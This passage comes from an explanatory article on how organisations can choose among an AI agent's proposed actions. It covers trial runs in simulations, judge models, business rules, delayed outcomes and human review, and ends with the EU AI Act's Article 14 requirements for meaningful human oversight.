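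Agents usually succeed at real tasks more often than this calculation suggests because they can correct some mistakes, for example by going back after opening the wrong page. If an agent corrects half of its mistakes, its success rate over 30 steps rises from 55% to 74%. If it can undo mistakes at all but two steps, the rate is 96%. A company with limited time for review should therefore review the few steps that can't be undone, such as the refund itself, and let the agent look up orders unsupervised.

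### Trying each action out first

Where a copy of the world does exist, a system can test each proposed action by letting an agent continue from it several times and counting how often the task succeeds. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, examined which agent should continue the run. They collected failed runs of small open models in text simulations, which could be restored to any earlier step. For each failure in ALFWorld, a simulated household, they considered about six alternative actions at each of three points. With five trial runs per action, choosing one repair took about 90 partial runs.

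The agent's own trial runs chose well. In ALFWorld, the actions they selected raised the chance of success by 71 percentage points more than random choices did. Trial runs by a different model gave worse choices, even when that model was stronger:

| Simulation | Agent that will act | Model used for trial runs | Gain over random choice, agent's own trial runs | Loss from using the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
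| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Tau2-bench (customer service) | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The figures are changes in the chance of success, except for WebShop, where they are changes in a reward between 0 and 1. In ALFWorld, twenty trial runs by the larger model helped no more than two by the agent itself.

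The stronger model picks the wrong step because it doesn't need the same help as the smaller agent. In one household task, the smaller agent gained most from going to the fridge at the start. The larger model already succeeded from there without any correction, so its trial runs showed no benefit from that action and led to the choice of a much later step. A newer version of the same agent can mislead in the same way. One round of training on successful repairs made it so much more capable that using its trial runs to choose for the old version lowered the old version's score by 55 to 60 points.

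This is consistent with the finding of Buvanesh and colleagues that an outside judge model chose better among a model's solutions, because the two tasks differ. A finished solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong whoever reads it, so a better judge helps. The value of an unfinished action depends on what the agent will do next, and the agent's own behaviour is the best guide to that.

Reading the log was a poor substitute for trial runs. On a set of ALFWorld failures that the researchers had picked because a repair was possible, a judge model that read the log chose actions that succeeded 53 percentage points less often than those chosen through the agent's own trial runs. The log didn't show what was inside closed containers, and when the researchers gave the judge that information, the gap fell to 19 points. In most deployed systems, the log also omits some relevant facts, such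 as whether the customer has already opened the parcel.

The customer-service result is weak evidence. Even the agent's own trial runs beat random choice by just under 10 points, the minimum Liao and Liang had set for an informative test, so there was little advantage for a worse method to lose. The agents were also far smaller than the ones companies use, so the size of the losses may not carry over, though the reason for them would apply to any two agents that behave differently.

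A simulation can also be wrong about the world. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) audited Cosmos Policy, a robot-control model, in the simulator RoboCasa. The scores for candidate actions contained little useful information, and the only selector usable on a deployed robot did worse than random choice. The audit also found a silent rendering fault that depended on the computing load, so the heavier search methods were the ones at risk.

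### What each way of choosing requires

Apart from agreement and self-judgement, an organisation without an answer key has four main options. For the customer's missing items, they would work like this:

| Way of choosing | What it needs | Use for the missing items | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | A system that can be copied or reset | Carry out each proposal on a copy and inspect the order | Differences between the copy and the real system |
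| Business rule | A condition written down in advance, and data to test it | Goods plus refund must equal the payment | Wrong actions that satisfy the rule |
| Delayed outcome | Time, and records that connect results to actions | See whether the customer complains again | The result of every proposal the company didn't choose |
| Qualified person | Competence, time and access to the evidence | A clerk picks a proposal before anything is sent | Mistakes that look reasonable |

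Business rules take very little effort to apply, so it makes sense to apply them first. Hospitals can check a proposed prescription against the patient's allergies, other drugs and weight, and a law firm can check that the cases cited in a memo exist. Such rules mostly catch actions that would be wrong for anyone, and they rarely establish that an action is right for a particular patient or client.

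A trial run suits work inside software. Many databases let a program make a set of changes, inspect the result and cancel everything before it becomes permanent, so an agent can test a refund in the real system. The trial has to stop before the bank transfer or the email. Its result can also become outdated, as when another customer books the last seat between the trial and the purchase.

Real-world outcomes are often known too late to help with the current choice, but they can improve later ones. A court rules, a tax office accepts or questions a return, and a patient recovers or comes back. Serious errors may take a long time to show up in these records. If one action in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer needs about 300 known outcomes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Outcomes are also ambiguous, because a client can lose a case despite excellent advice.

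Review by a qualified person is the most general option and the most expensive. A reviewer can consider things no rule anticipated, such as a patient's wishes or a request that makes no sense. In the experiments on human review, though, people approved a large share of wrong outputs, particularly when each step looked sensible. Rules and trial runs can remove some wrong proposals before review, which makes an approved proposal more likely to be right even if the reviewer gets no better at spotting errors.

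### What European law asks of the person who approves

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene in the operation of systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include tools that help judges research and interpret the law, systems that triage emergency patients, and many medical devices. A law firm's own research assistant or a shop's refund agent would usually not count as high-risk.

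The article requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

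As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Article 14 doesn't set a number of options that a person must see, so its wording allows a system to make twenty attempts, select one and ask a doctor to approve it. The doctor can still provide real oversight of that single proposal, as the article intends, if they have the patient's record, enough time and a practical way to refuse. A doctor who must approve sixty proposals an hour has little chance to use their formal power to refuse.

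Selecting one attempt can hide information the doctor needs to interpret the output and resist relying on it. In the chest-pain example, the approval screen might show only "heartburn" with a well-argued explanation, and the doctor would not learn that five of the twenty attempts suggested a heart attack. Showing the strongest rejected alternative and how many attempts supported it comes closer to what the article calls for.

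Showing the doctor every attempt would also fail, because nobody has time to read twenty records. A short list of options with different consequences would be more useful. The doctor also has to see the list before the agent sends the prescription, because reversing the decision does little good once the patient has taken the drug.
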